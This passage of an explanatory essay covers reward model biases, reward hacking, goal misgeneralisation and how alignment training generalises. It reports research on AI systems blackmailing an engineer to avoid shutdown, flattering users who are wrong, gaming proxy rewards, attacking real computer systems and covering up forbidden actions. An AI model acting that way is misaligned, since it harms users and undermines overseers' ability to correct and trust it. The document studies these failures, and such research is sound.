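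All three designs received the user's objective as an input, but companies rarely know that objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices. The two researchers consider it best to assign prompts to raters at random, which would break the link between what people ask and what they like.

### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such biases in five openly available reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. To test for a length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a correct answer of about 480 words. The older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones favoured short answers, and sometimes scored a short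 wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also finds that ordinary reward models give lower scores to longer answers in maths.

All five models penalised doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models ranked the one that expressed no doubt higher.

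To test for agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt and recorded how often the model favoured an answer that agreed with it.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
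| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Each model had ranked the correct answer highest without the suggestion, so lack of knowledge does not explain the errors in the first column.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and the order of answers by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections. The method did not work for agreement, because it could not make the models agree less with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer's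 style resembled that of particular language models.

A benchmark for reward models can contain proxies too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for them and applies it to the benchmark that Fein and colleagues used. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer, while in another part, length and formatting predicted the rejected one. A reward model could score well on such questions without judging the content. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that when another benchmark, RM-Bench, controlled for style in its hardest questions, many reward models did little better than guess.

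### What optimisation adds

Unlike a diagnostic model, which scores whichever patients arrive, a reward model scores answers from a language model that is being trained to get high scores. That training selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 99% of a language model's possible answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are flattering answers with a true quality of 2 and a score of 12. The reward model still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens if a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

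| Answers generated | Chance that a flattering one wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 2.0 |

Selecting lightly for a proxy helps a great deal, but selecting heavily for it gives worse results than not selecting at all. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some way of behaving above a better one. Almost any imperfect proxy meets that definition, so what matters in practice is how strongly training optimizes for the proxy.

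Developers limit the push towards high scores by penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If one answer scores five points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 5 and 148 when β is 1.

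Correcting one known bias in a reward can lead training to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted points for length. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the length penalty caused none of these problems. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which add length, and reward models already give higher scores to confident answers.

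The experiment used one small language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but the argument about testing is more general. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Whether a correction works depends on which answers the language model will produce after training, and those may be rare or absent in the set. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to distinguish the two. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting against the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and agreement in the resulting answers.

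### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can learn a proxy even if the reward is correct. The simplest case is imitation. For example, a network might learn to drive from video recorded inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The recordings can't correct it. Letting the network drive, or asking an expert what to do in selected situations, can correct it because either one separates the light from the reasons for braking.

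In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

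Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always coincided, so the rewards were the same for both goals. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped more. In Waterbirds, by contrast, networks still used the background even though 5% of the training images were exceptions. One possible reason is that exceptions are harder to memorise in a game whose levels vary so much. In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training also went there when it was elsewhere. Modestly varying the cheese's position during training helped less than moving the coin had, and the agents kept using location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

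It can be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. In the CoinRun agents, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies for the coin. The reward estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, which alone would suggest that the agents were heading for the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials.

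In such cases, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned it reward. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although they needed only half.

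### How far alignment training carries over

Language models that act as agents raise the same question on a larger scale. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

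| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test eventually improved the score to nearly zero, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training had made the score a poor proxy for good behaviour. The advice data looked much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet the model trained on it did best in the broader audit. The content of the answers also mattered a lot, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

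Other evidence suggests that, as in CoinRun, training examples alone do not always determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

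How similar a prompt is to the training data also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. These models misbehaved less on prompts that the original model represented as less similar to the training examples. If the effect of good training weakens in the same way, the success of the advice data may mean that a model represents giving ethical advice and facing a dilemma as similar, even though they look different to people. Nobody has shown this for the advice data.

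Kutasov and colleagues' results come from experiments on older models, and more recent experience has been less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since some training methods generalize much better than others, but developers can't yet count on alignment training to generalize.

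### Does broad pretraining supply the right concepts?

Many researchers expect these problems to shrink as models learn from more text. CoinRun agents started with no concept of a coin, whereas language models are trained on countless descriptions of what people want and why, and on scientific papers that explain what causes what. People also learn most of their science from books, without running the experiments. Another argument is that larger models find more compact descriptions of their data, so the real causes, which explain all of the data, should replace proxies that work only in some places.

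Sceptics reply that even a vast amount of text can leave out the deciding variable. In the tea example, the share of people in sunglasses who want iced tea depends on how often it is hot where the data come from. A capable model might guess from other clues, such as sunscreen sales, that something like the weather causes the pattern. But it would need weather records or the results of an experiment to be sure. Mistaking sunglasses for a cause would matter more once the model acted on its predictions, for instance by giving away sunglasses to sell tea. Further training in the new setting may help, or it may just teach the model the proxies that work there.

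A model can also have the right concept and fail to use it. The reward models in Fein and colleagues' test ranked the right answer highest until a user suggested a wrong one, so their bias toward agreement overrode information they already had. Imaging networks, likewise, can encode information without using it. Pretraining may make the problem easier to fix, as it did for the bird networks that needed only a new last layer, but the fix still requires examples that separate the intended concept from its proxies.

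Kutasov and colleagues found signs that pretraining supplies unwanted patterns along with useful ones. They think Claude misbehaved in the fictional scenarios mainly because its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, did not cover them, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in a dramatic story, probably including a good deal of science fiction. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when it was given a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.
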